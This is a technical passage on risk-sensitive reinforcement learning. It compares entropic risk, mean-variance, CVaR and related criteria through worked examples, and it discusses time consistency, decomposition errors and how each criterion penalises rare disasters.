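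If the process has no last step, discounting still shrinks the effective β over time, so the agent can switch after T steps to the policy that maximises the mean. Switching lowers its ERM by at most βγ^(2T)Δ²/8, where Δ is the range. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and Δ = 1000, the loss from switching after 100 steps is at most about 0.04. This saves computation, but the agent ignores risk from then on.

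### The optimality front

Using the grid means solving many entropic problems that may all have the same solution. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* proposes finding every policy that is optimal for some β, and calls the set of these policies and their β ranges the *optimality front*.

In a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, the front is finite. For each policy, the average of exp(−βG) is a sum of exponentials in β. If there are n possible returns, two different sums are equal for at most n − 1 values of β. The ranking of any two policies can therefore reverse only a finite number of times, and the best policy stays the same between breakpoints.

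The machine example from the previous section has two breakpoints. After a fault, the operator is indifferent between repairing and carrying on when

$$e^{4\beta} = \frac34 + \frac14\,e^{8\beta}$$

which gives exp(4β) = 3, or β ≈ 0.275. A similar calculation shows that the operator starts to refuse the extra order at β ≈ 0.549. At the same value, running slowly becomes better than running fast.

| Range of β | Plan | Mean | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 50% |
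| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.275 | Run fast, accept the order, carry on after a fault | 3.25 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 0.275 to 0.549 | Run fast, accept the order, repair a fault | 2.75 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.549 | Run slowly, then stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger problems have far too many pairs of policies to solve an equation for each, so the paper's algorithm moves through the values of β in jumps that are guaranteed not to cross a breakpoint. Suppose that at the current β the best action's ERM exceeds the second-best action's by U, and returns span a range R. Changing β can alter each ERM by only a limited amount, so the best action stays the best as long as β changes by less than βU/R. At β = 0 this limit is zero, but another bound allows a jump of 8U/R².

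For the decision about repairs, the means at β = 0 differ by 2 and the range is 8, so the algorithm can jump to β = 0.25. At that point the two actions differ by only 0.18, so the next safe jump is less than 0.006. Close to a breakpoint, the algorithm switches to a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. It can therefore miss a policy that is optimal only on an interval shorter than that step. In one test with two actions, it needed 22 evaluations, while a uniform grid of the same precision needed 800.

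The full method, DOLFIN, works backwards from the last step. For each state and each interval of β, it stores the whole distribution of future return under the best policy. One step earlier, it uses these distributions to compare actions and splits an interval wherever the best action changes. The proven upper bound on the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, but the front for the paper's inventory problem contained only 20 policies.

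Once the front is complete, the user can calculate the criterion they care about for each policy on it and pick the best. The same front can be used for every CVaR level and every threshold. If the operator wants to avoid a return of −2 or less, the second and third plans in the table both do so with certainty, and the operator can choose to run fast and repair faults because that plan has the higher mean.

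Choosing the policy on the front with the highest CVaR gives a CVaR at least as high as maximising EVaR would. The policy with the highest EVaR is on the front, and its CVaR is no lower than its EVaR, so the chosen policy's CVaR is at least as high as the best achievable EVaR. This guarantee is weak for a risk like policy A's, because EVaR can be hundreds of units below CVaR.

Choosing from the front by CVaR can also give a strictly better result than choosing by EVaR. At α = 50%, EVaR selects running slowly and stopping, which has a CVaR of 1, while CVaR selects the first plan in the table, which has a CVaR of 1.5. Neither method finds the best plan, which is to run fast, stop if the machine is sound and carry on after a fault. That plan has a CVaR of 2, but it isn't on the front because any β high enough to make the operator refuse the order also makes the operator repair the fault.

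## What CVaR measures and how it is optimised over many steps

The plan that the optimality front missed calls for caution while the machine is sound and a gamble after a fault. To see why it has the highest CVaR at 50%, we can again look at how much the score changes when one outcome improves slightly. Raising an outcome with probability p by a tiny amount ε raises CVaR by pε times a weight. The weight is 1/α for outcomes below the α-quantile and 0 for outcomes above it. An outcome exactly at the quantile may lie only partly inside the worst α of cases, in which case its weight is between 0 and 1/α.

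At α = 5%, CVaR gives every outcome below the quantile a weight of 20, so Policy A's loss of 1000 has the same weight as a loss of a million would. The ERM, by contrast, always gives a worse outcome a higher weight.

CVaR ignores everything above the quantile. If a policy returns 0 in its worst 5% of episodes, its CVaR at 5% is 0 whether the other episodes return 1 or 1000. Researchers therefore often use CVaR together with the mean. Chow and colleagues, for example, optimise the average result under a limit on the CVaR.

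CVaR is the average of the outcomes below the quantile. At α = 5%, a policy that loses 100 in each of its worst 5% of episodes scores the same as one that loses 200 in half of its worst 5% and nothing in the other half. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore risk-neutral inside the tail, and CVaR averages a disaster rarer than α with milder outcomes.

The operator plans to carry on after a fault, despite the risk of losing 8, because only the mean of the returns that follow a fault affects the CVaR. A fault has probability 1/4, so all of those returns fit into the worst half. The operator loses 4 by repairing and 2 on average by carrying on.

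### Coherence

CVaR is well regarded partly because it is coherent, a property that Artzner and colleagues introduced in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Three of the four axioms of coherence are monotonicity, positive homogeneity and the requirement that adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state the fourth as convexity for costs. For returns it becomes concavity, so a blend of two returns, such as half of each, scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores.

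Given positive homogeneity, concavity means that the score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so diversification never looks harmful. VaR does not always satisfy this condition. Suppose a loan loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Its VaR at 5% is 0. With two such loans that are independent, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is −100. The CVaR at 5% is −80 for one loan and about −103 for the pair, which is better than −160, the sum of the separate scores.

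Under the static ERM, discounting makes the agent less cautious about later gambles. Positive homogeneity, the only one of the four axioms that the ERM lacks, also prevents this under CVaR. With γ = 0.95, policy A's gamble at step 50 has a 5% CVaR of −20 in the units of that step, the same as at step 0.

Coherent criteria can differ widely in how much weight they give to disasters. Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that the mean and the worst case are both coherent, and so is any weighted average of coherent measures. A criterion that gives 99% of its weight to the mean and 1% to CVaR therefore passes all four tests.

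### Writing CVaR as a maximum

Planning with CVaR usually starts from the form that Rockafellar and Uryasev found. For returns it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b - G,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

We can think of b as a target. A higher target raises the first term, but each unit of expected shortfall below the target reduces the total by 1/α.

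Raising b by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and P(G < b)/α units to the penalty. It is therefore worth raising the target until the probability of falling short reaches α, which happens at the VaR. At that target, only the quantiles below α contribute to the shortfall, and the expression becomes

$$b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \left(b - \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\right)du = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

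which is the definition of CVaR.

For policy A at α = 5%, a target of 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.001 × 1000 = −20, the correct CVaR. A target of −100 gives −118 and a target of 10 gives −210. The formula works unchanged for distributions with jumps.

This is close to the version of semivariance that measures shortfalls from a fixed target, but the penalty is proportional to the shortfall rather than to its square, and the maximisation finds the target for a given α.

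### A plan that the agent would abandon

CVaR is not time consistent. To see this, suppose α = 0.5 and a fair coin decides where the agent goes. Heads gives a sure 10, and tails leads to a state where the agent can take a safe 0 or accept a gamble that returns −2 or +4 with equal probability.

| Choice after tails | Possible returns from the start | CVaR at 50%, judged at the start | CVaR at 50%, judged after tails |
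| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | −2, 4 or 10 | 1 | −2 |

Before the coin is tossed, the worst half of the outcomes are those that follow tails. The gamble's CVaR is the average of −2 and 4, which is 1, so it beats the safe option. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent calculates CVaR at the same 50% level over the remaining outcomes. The worst half is now just the loss of 2, which was the worst quarter before the toss, so the agent prefers the safe option.

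If the agent keeps to its original plan, its attitude to risk depends on its luck. After tails it behaves like an agent that maximises the mean. After heads it doesn't care what it gets as long as the return stays above 4, so it would be indifferent between a sure 5 and a sure 1000. For avoiding disasters, the behaviour after bad luck is more worrying, because an agent that has already had a mishap may take further risks if they improve the average.

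### Tracking the amount still needed

To find the plan with the highest CVaR at the start, we can use the maximum over b. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) did this in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, using another name for CVaR. They worked with costs, and Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, restate the method for rewards. Choosing the policy and choosing the target are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter:

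$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max(b - G,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

With b fixed, the agent can solve the inner problem backwards with the same kind of augmented state that Xia and Yu use for variance, the ordinary state s and the amount y still needed to reach the target. At the start y equals b. If W(s, y) is the smallest expected shortfall from that point on, then without discounting

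$$W(s, y) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,W(s',\, y - r)\,\right]$$

and W is max(y, 0) after the last step. With discounting, the agent also divides the remaining amount by γ after each step, which converts it into the units of the next step.

In the coin example, the agent reaches the tails state still needing b. The expected shortfall is then max(b, 0) if it takes the safe option, and the average of max(b + 2, 0) and max(b − 4, 0) if it gambles.

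| Target b | Shortfall with the safe option | Shortfall with the gamble | Best choice after tails | Score at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Safe | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Gamble | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | Gamble | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | Gamble | −1 |

The best score is 1, which the agent gets by gambling with any target between 4 and 10. An agent with a target of 4 after tails still prefers to gamble, because gambling leaves the smaller expected shortfall. The inconsistency returns only if the agent discards its target and computes a new CVaR.

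The search over b has to cover the whole range of targets. For a single policy, the score has one peak or one flat top as b changes, but when the agent can switch policies, the score may rise, level off and rise again. In the example, it is flat at 0 between targets of 0 and 2, so a search that starts there and only moves uphill would never find the gamble.

The main drawback of the method is the extra variable y. Even if the problem has finitely many states, y can take a continuum of values, and the agent needs a best action for each combination of s and y. When rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, the remaining amount y takes only as many values as the running total did in the mean-variance problem. With discounting, y can take many more values, because dividing by γ at each step produces new fractions.

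### Rewards at every step

Muni and colleagues identify two further difficulties when a discounted process has no last step. One is that the augmented problem puts all information about CVaR in the final shortfall, so a learning agent gets no reward signal until the end, even if the original problem gives a reward at every step.

The other difficulty is that the repeated updates used to solve such a problem can converge to the wrong answer. With no rewards along the way, each update only averages the old values and multiplies them by γ. If the calculation starts from a bounded function, the values shrink towards 0 everywhere, and when every value is 0 there is no way to tell which action is best. The updates converge to the right answer only if they start from a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is hard to keep a neural network's approximation within that class.

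Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. If the agent still needs y and receives r, its new reward is

$$\tilde r = \max(y,\, 0) - \max(y - r,\, 0)$$

Suppose the target is 10, there is no discounting, and the rewards are 3, 4 and 5. The first two count in full, but the third counts as 3 because the agent needs only 3 more to reach the target. If the agent then loses 6, the first 2 units remove its surplus above the target, so the loss counts as a reward of −4.

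When we add up these rewards, each intermediate shortfall appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is max(b, 0) minus the final shortfall. For a fixed target, max(b, 0) is a constant, so the best policy stays the same. If U(b) is the largest expected sum of the new rewards, the outer search becomes

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{\max(b,\,0)}{\alpha} + \frac{U(b)}{\alpha} \right\}$$

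Now the updates converge from any bounded starting point. If every reward lies between −R and R, every discounted return lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the agent can restrict y to that range.

To get a finite problem, Muni and colleagues put y on an even grid and round it after each step. They assume that rewards are never positive, which a constant shift can always arrange. Always rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding in the other gives an upper bound. With grid spacing Δ, each bound lies within

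$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the true optimum. The division by α makes small tails expensive. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.95 and α = 5%, returns range from −20 to 0. To guarantee an error of at most 1% of this range, we need about 76,000 grid values for every ordinary state. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a coarser grid may do as well in practice. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 values on a map where a robot loses 1 per step and 10 whenever it enters a crater. As α fell, the robot increasingly took a longer route with fewer crater entries.

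The table needs to be calculated only once for all values of α, because it contains the best action for every possible target and α is used only in the final search over b. The experiments use small problems with tables of values, and Muni and colleagues leave combining the method with neural networks to future work.

### Tracking the risk level

An older line of work tries to avoid the running total. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from the fact that CVaR is the lowest possible mean return when we may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. They imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of each transition between states by any factor, as long as the product of the factors along any complete path is at most 1/α. They prove that the lowest mean return the adversary can force equals the CVaR of the whole return.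 A policy with a good CVaR is therefore also robust to errors in the transition probabilities that stay within this limit.

At α = 5%, the adversary's budget is 20. If it makes an early mishap four times as likely, it can make any later outcome at most five times as likely. After the mishap, the tail fraction is therefore 20% instead of 5%.

Pflug and Pichler had already turned this idea into a formula for a fixed policy. Let ξ(s') be the factor for moving to state s'. Then, leaving out the reward of the current step,

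$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(G \mid s')$$

where no factor exceeds 1/α and the changed probabilities sum to 1. In the coin example with the gamble, the minimum doubles the probability of tails and sets that of heads to 0. The risk level after tails is 0.5 × 2 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so the formula gives the correct value of 1.

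To find a good policy as well as evaluate one, Chow and colleagues add the current risk level y to the state and insert a choice of action at each step:

$$V(s, y) = \max_a \left\{ r + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\,V\bigl(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\bigr) \right\}$$

Using y is attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the rewards. Their algorithm calculates values at a grid of levels and interpolates between them. They claimed that it finds the globally optimal policy for every starting state and every α at once, and ran it on maps with thousands of states.

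### Where the decomposition fails

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the claim is wrong. Its counterexample resembles the coin problem, again with α = 0.5. The agent moves with equal probability to one of two states. The first returns a sure 10. In the second, the agent chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

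If the agent always takes the safe option, the worst half of its returns is all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of 0.2 of probability at −50 and 0.3 at 10:

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14$$

The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0. The recursion over risk levels reports 4.

To find the source of the error, let q be the probability that the adversary assigns to the state with the choice. Since the real probability is 1/2 and α is also 1/2, the risk level in that state equals q. For each q we can calculate the lowest mean that the adversary can force with each action:

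| Adversary's choice of q | Safe option | Gamble | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all q | 0 | −14 | 4 |

To get the true CVaR, the agent must commit to an action before the adversary picks the worst q for that action. The agent chooses the better of 0 and −14, which is 0. The recursion reverses this order, so the agent sees q first and can gamble when q is 1 and play safe when q is 0.4. No actual policy can do both, because a real agent isn't given a q when it reaches the state.

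In general, moving second can only help the agent, so the recursion may overestimate the score but never underestimate it, and overestimating is the dangerous error in a safety application. A finer grid doesn't remove the gap between 0 and 4, which exists even with exact calculation. In another example from Hau and colleagues, the recursion also returns a suboptimal policy. Several later papers had relied on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

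Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Planning with the amount still needed also remains correct, and gives the right answer of 0 in the counterexample, because it interchanges two maximisations rather than a maximisation and a minimisation. For the same reason, Hau and colleagues can prove that a decomposition over risk levels works for VaR, where the risk levels appear in a maximisation. For EVaR, they found that a published decomposition fails even when the policy is fixed. They give one that is correct for evaluating a policy, but it also fails to find the best policy.

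Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to inconsistent risk levels. When a policy depends on the risk level, the same level must both select the action and record how much of the budget the adversary has spent. The reported score is correct only if the worst reweighting of complete histories can be split into steps so that the resulting levels select the actions the agent took.

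In the counterexample, the recursion gives q = 0.6, where both actions score the same. If the policy plays safe at levels up to 0.6 and gambles above, the agent arrives with a level of 0.6 and plays safe. The worst half of its returns then comes entirely from visits to this state, which corresponds to a level of 1, where the policy would have gambled. No level is consistent with both the action taken and the resulting tail, so the reported value of 4 differs from the true CVaR of 0.

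Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy can't always be optimal for every initial risk level. In their example, a state offers three actions, and a different one is best for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agent always reaches this state with a current level of 0.5, so a policy that depends only on the state and the current level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. Muni and colleagues' table avoids the conflict because agents with different initial levels can start with different targets.

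### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

Another response is to change the objective so that an ordinary backward calculation solves it. Nested CVaR does this in the same way as the recursive entropic objective, with CVaR in place of the ERM:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(V(s')\bigr) \right\}$$

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective iterated CVaR. The agent doesn't need to track a running total or risk level, because the best action depends only on the step and the current state. The objective is also time consistent. In the original coin example, the agent takes the safe 0 after tails, as it planned at the start. The nested score is the worst half of 0 and 10, which is 0.

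Time-consistent scores must consist of one-step measures nested inside each other, provided that the scores are monotone, a known current reward is simply added to the score, and zero rewards score zero. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite an earlier proof of this by Ruszczyński.

Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step, so it can be much lower than the average of the worst α of returns. Suppose an agent faces 20 steps and loses 1 at each step with probability 5%, independently. The average number of losses is 1, and the CVaR of the whole return at 5% is about −3.4. The nested score is −20, because the worst 5% of cases at each step are all losses and the score therefore counts a loss at every step, although the probability of 20 losses in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. If completing all the steps earned a bonus of 10, an agent that maximises the CVaR of the whole return would score the task at 6.6 and accept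 it, while a nested agent would score it at −10 and refuse.

The CVaR of the whole return limits how much the adversary can distort probabilities over the entire path, whereas nested CVaR resets that limit at every step. Du and colleagues show that over H steps, nested CVaR can inflate the probability of reaching a state by a factor of up to 1/α^(H−1). With α = 5% and five steps, the maximum factor is 160,000. As α approaches 0, the nested objective becomes the worst possible return of the whole episode.

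They see the caution of nested CVaR as an advantage. They think it suits clinical treatment or unmanned helicopters, where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage, while the CVaR of the whole return suits finance, where a bad situation is costly but not fatal. Muni and colleagues object that nested scores are harder to interpret and often lead to overly conservative behaviour.

The weight nested CVaR gives to a disaster depends on how the disaster unfolds. Policy A loses 1000 with probability 0.1%. If the loss happens in a single step, the policy's nested score at 5% is −20, the same as its ordinary CVaR. If the loss instead requires three safeguards to fail one after another, each with probability 10%, the overall probability is still 0.1% and the CVaR of the whole return is still −20. But each failure is more likely than 5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes at each step are all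 failures, and the nested score is −1000. A designer may welcome this extra weight on accidents that develop in stages, but it comes from the number of steps in the model, not from the probability or size of the loss.

Nesting can also hide a disaster. Let α be 50%, and suppose that a fair coin leads either to a sure 0 or to a gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.1 and wins 50 otherwise. The CVaR of the whole return is −10, because the worst half contains the loss with probability 0.05. In the nested calculation, the gamble is worth

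$$\frac{0.1 \times (-100) + 0.4 \times 50}{0.5} = 20$$

The worst half of the coin toss is therefore the branch with the sure 0, so the nested score is 0. The loss of 100 does not affect the score, and neither would a slightly larger loss.

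## How each penalty grows with the probability and size of a disaster

In every example so far, policy A has lost 1000 with probability 0.001. To vary the size and probability of the disaster, suppose a policy loses L with probability p and otherwise returns 0. We call the negative of its score the *charge*. An agent would accept any certain loss smaller than the charge to avoid the gamble.

The mean return is −pL and the variance is pL² − (pL)², or p(1 − p)L². The mean-variance charge is therefore

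$$pL + \lambda\,p(1-p)L^2$$

For the ERM, the average of exp(−βG) is 1 − p from the ordinary outcome plus p·exp(βL) from the disaster, so the charge is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\beta L}\right)$$

If p is below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains the whole disaster and α − p of probability at 0, so the CVaR penalty is the average loss, pL/α. If p is α or more, the worst fraction α consists entirely of disasters and the penalty is L. Both values use the integral definition of CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that some other definitions can lose coherence when the distribution has jumps.

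### How the charge grows with the size of the loss

With p = 0.001, the charges are as follows:

| Loss L | Expected loss | Mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | ERM, β = 0.01 | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 13.8 | 10 |
| 1000 | 1 | 11.0 | 314 | 20 |
| 2000 | 2 | 42.0 | 1309 | 40 |

Doubling the loss from 1000 to 2000 doubles the CVaR charge and quadruples the variance term, from 9.99 to 39.96. The ERM charge rises by 995, almost all of the extra loss, even though the disaster still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

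When βL is small, exp(βL) is close to 1 + βL, and the ERM charge is close to the expected loss pL. To see what happens for large losses, we can take the factor p·exp(βL) out of the logarithm:

$$L - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\beta L}\right)$$

The last term shrinks to zero as L grows, so the charge approaches the loss minus a constant, log(1/p)/β, which is larger for rarer losses. For p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the constant is about 691. The charge for a loss of 1000 is then 314, close to the approximation of 1000 − 691 = 309. For a loss of 2000, the approximation is accurate to within 0.001.

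The change happens around the point where L equals the discount. One more unit of loss raises the charge by

$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta L}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta L}}$$

This is p when L is near 0, about one half when L is log(1/p)/β, and close to 1 when L is somewhat larger. Because the discount depends on the logarithm of p, making the disaster a thousand times rarer only moves the halfway point from L = 691 to L = 1382.

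The ERM gives little weight to losses well below the changeover. In the table, its penalty for a loss of 100 is smaller than CVaR's, and it stays smaller up to a loss of roughly 450. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) distinguishes criteria like the ERM from coherent ones like CVaR by their non-linear response to the size of a loss. This response is an advantage for someone worried about catastrophe, provided that β puts the changeover below the losses that count as catastrophic.

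### How the charge grows with its probability

Now fix the loss at 1000 and vary p:

| Probability p | Mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | ERM, β = 0.01 | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 116 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 11.0 | 314 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 540 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1000 | 770 | 1000 |
| 0.5 | 3000 | 931 | 1000 |

The ERM gives the largest penalty in the first four rows. If a safety measure cuts the probability of disaster from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, an agent using the ERM would give up as much as 198 for it, compared with 18 for an agent using CVaR and about 10 for one using the mean-variance objective.

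CVaR stops responding to the probability of a disaster, p, once p reaches the tail level α. When α is 5%, a 10% chance of losing 1000 and a 50% chance of losing 1000 both get a penalty of 1000, so an agent that maximises CVaR is indifferent between them.

With λ = 0.01, the mean-variance charge for a 50% chance of losing 1000 is 3000, three times the loss itself, so the agent would rather lose 2000 for certain. The agent can make this kind of mistake whenever the charge exceeds the loss L, which happens when p is above 1/(λL) and below 1. In this example, that means any probability between 10% and 100%. The variance penalty can therefore violate monotonicity even when the only uncertainty is about a loss.

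### A certain loss of 25

Suppose an agent can avoid policy A's gamble, a 0.1% chance of losing 1000, by accepting a certain loss of 25. Under CVaR at 5%, the gamble's charge is only 20, so the agent keeps the gamble. The charge is 314 under ERM with β = 0.01 and 50.95 under mean-variance with λ = 0.05, so an agent using either of these criteria accepts the certain loss.

This result is uncomfortable because CVaR is meant to protect against the tail. The certain loss of 25 makes up all of the worst 5% of outcomes that CVaR averages, while the loss of 1000 makes up only a fiftieth of them. For any disaster rarer than 5%, the penalty is 20 times the expected loss, regardless of the particular combination of probability and size. A 0.1% chance of losing 1000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million both have an expected loss of 1, so both have a penalty of 20.

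The parameters matter as much as the criterion. An agent using CVaR gives up the 25 if α is below 4%. One using the ERM does so only if β is above about 0.0049, and one using the mean-variance objective only if λ is above about 0.024. At λ = 0.01, the value in the tables, the mean-variance agent also keeps the gamble.

The ERM can also give unreasonable answers. At β = 0.01, the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million is 998,618, so an insurer with this attitude to risk would ask for a premium of almost the full million. Such caution might make sense for an irrecoverable loss, but it would stop the agent from doing anything that carries even a tiny risk of one.

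### Looking further into the tail

The simplest defense of CVaR is to lower α. Policy A's penalty rises to 100 at α = 1% and to the full 1000 at 0.1%. At either level, the agent gives up 25 to avoid the gamble.

But a level low enough to account for very rare disasters can lead the agent to accept frequent ones. At α = 0.1%, an even chance of losing 999 has a charge of 999, so the agent prefers it to policy A, which almost never loses anything. A lower α also leaves fewer observations from which to estimate the tail, a problem that *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) tries to solve.

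We can avoid relying on one level by using several at once. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, start from the objection that CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, can't distinguish tails with the same mean. Their criterion calculates the CVaR charge at each level, subtracts an allowance for that level, and takes the largest result:

$$\max_i \left\{\text{charge at level } \alpha_i - r_i\right\}$$

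The allowances r_i grow as the levels move further into the tail. Suppose the allowance is 0 at the 5% level and 500 at the 0.1% level. Policy A's charge is then the larger of 20 and 1000 − 500, which is 500. The charge is still 25 for the certain loss of 25, and it is 999 for the even chance of losing 999. The agent therefore ranks the certain loss first, policy A second and the even chance last.

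Burzoni and colleagues illustrate the method with two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125 and the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average of the worst 1% of outcomes is about 1.33 for both. When they add a limit on the worst 0.25% with an allowance of 0.1, the charge for the wider distribution rises to 1.45 and the charge for the narrower one stays at 1.33.

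They also applied a version with levels of 5% and 1% to daily returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from 1999 to mid-2020. It was close to ordinary CVaR most of the time, but visibly larger during the dot-com crash of 2000, the 2008 crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The drawback is that the user has to choose a whole schedule of allowances. Burzoni and colleagues suggest setting separate allowances for events that happen once in a hundred, a thousand or a hundred thousand times, as fractions of a firm's available capital. Because the allowances are fixed amounts, the criterion is generally not positively homogeneous. If we divide all returns by ten and leave the allowance at 500, policy A's charge falls to 2, the same as under CVaR at 5% alone.

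### Capping the probability of disaster

A designer could respond more directly by defining what counts as a disaster and limiting its probability. For example, the designer could maximise the mean while requiring that the chance of losing 500 or more be at most one in ten thousand. This limit excludes policy A and permits the certain loss of 25.

The probability of disaster can be easier to optimise than CVaR. If the disaster is an event in the environment, such as a collision that ends the episode, we can record 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of this number is the probability of disaster, and a backward calculation can evaluate it without tracking the return accumulated so far. If the disaster means that the total return falls below a threshold, the agent has to track the accumulated return, as it does for CVaR.

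Penalizing the probability of disaster instead of capping it is equivalent to exaggerating the loss. If the objective subtracts K times the probability of disaster from the mean return, it equals the mean return the agent would have if the loss from disaster were L + K instead of L. The agent prefers the certain loss of 25 to policy A's gamble only if K is more than 24,000, which means treating the loss of 1000 as a loss of more than 25,000.

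Chapman and colleagues treat a probability cap as a special case of a broader safety requirement. Their *risk-sensitive safe set* contains the starting states from which some policy can keep the CVaR of the worst constraint violation at or below a given limit. If a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0, CVaR at α = 1 is the probability of a violation. If violations are instead measured by size and α is smaller, the requirement also depends on their severity.

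A plain cap on the probability of a large loss does not depend on how large the loss is. If it allows an agent to lose 500 with probability one in ten thousand, it also allows the agent to lose a million with that probability, and the agent has no reason to reduce the risk further once it satisfies the cap. Burzoni and colleagues describe Loss VaR, a measure similar to their own, which sets a cap for every loss level, with lower probabilities for larger losses. Its score is the amount we would have to add to the return to satisfy all the caps.

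### Which errors in the model each criterion guards against

The worst-case forms of these criteria are simple when only one loss is possible, because the adversary chooses only q, the altered probability of disaster. In Grand-Clément's terms, CVaR puts a hard limit on the change, while the ERM allows any change but penalizes it.

Under CVaR, the adversary sets q to p/α, or to 1 if that is smaller, and the expected loss qL equals the charge.

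Under the ERM, the adversary maximises

$$qL - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\,q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\right]$$

where the bracket is the relative entropy between the two models. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{\beta L}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The adversary multiplies the odds of disaster by exp(βL), so it distorts the probability of a larger loss much more. For policy A, this gives the 95.7% calculated earlier.

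The variance penalty has a worst-case reading only in its monotone version, which replaces relative entropy with a chi-square penalty. This penalty, which Wang and colleagues call the relative Gini concentration index, is the average squared relative change in the probabilities. With two outcomes it is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and the adversary maximises

$$qL - \frac{(q-p)^2}{4\lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

The maximum is at q = p + 2λp(1 − p)L, and substituting this value gives the mean-variance charge. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) also finds that the chi-square criterion agrees with the mean-variance objective wherever that objective is monotone. Once L exceeds 1/(2λp), the formula gives a probability above 1, so the monotone version caps q at 1. From there, the charge rises by one unit for each extra unit of loss, as it eventually does under the ERM.

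For a rare disaster, the adversary's increase in probability is about 2λ times the expected loss. The worst-case probabilities for two disasters that both have an expected loss of 1 show how differently the criteria treat size:

| | 0.1% chance of losing 1000 | One-in-a-million chance of losing a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR at 5% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Monotone mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
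| ERM, β = 0.01 | 95.7% | almost 100% |

The monotone mean-variance penalty starts to grow one-for-one with the size of the disaster when that size reaches 1/(2λp), whereas the ERM gets close to one-for-one growth soon after log(1/p)/β. If we set β = 0.01 and λ = 0.005 so that the criteria match for small risks, these sizes are 100,000 and 691 for a disaster with probability 0.001. For a probability of one in a million, they are 100 million and 1,382.

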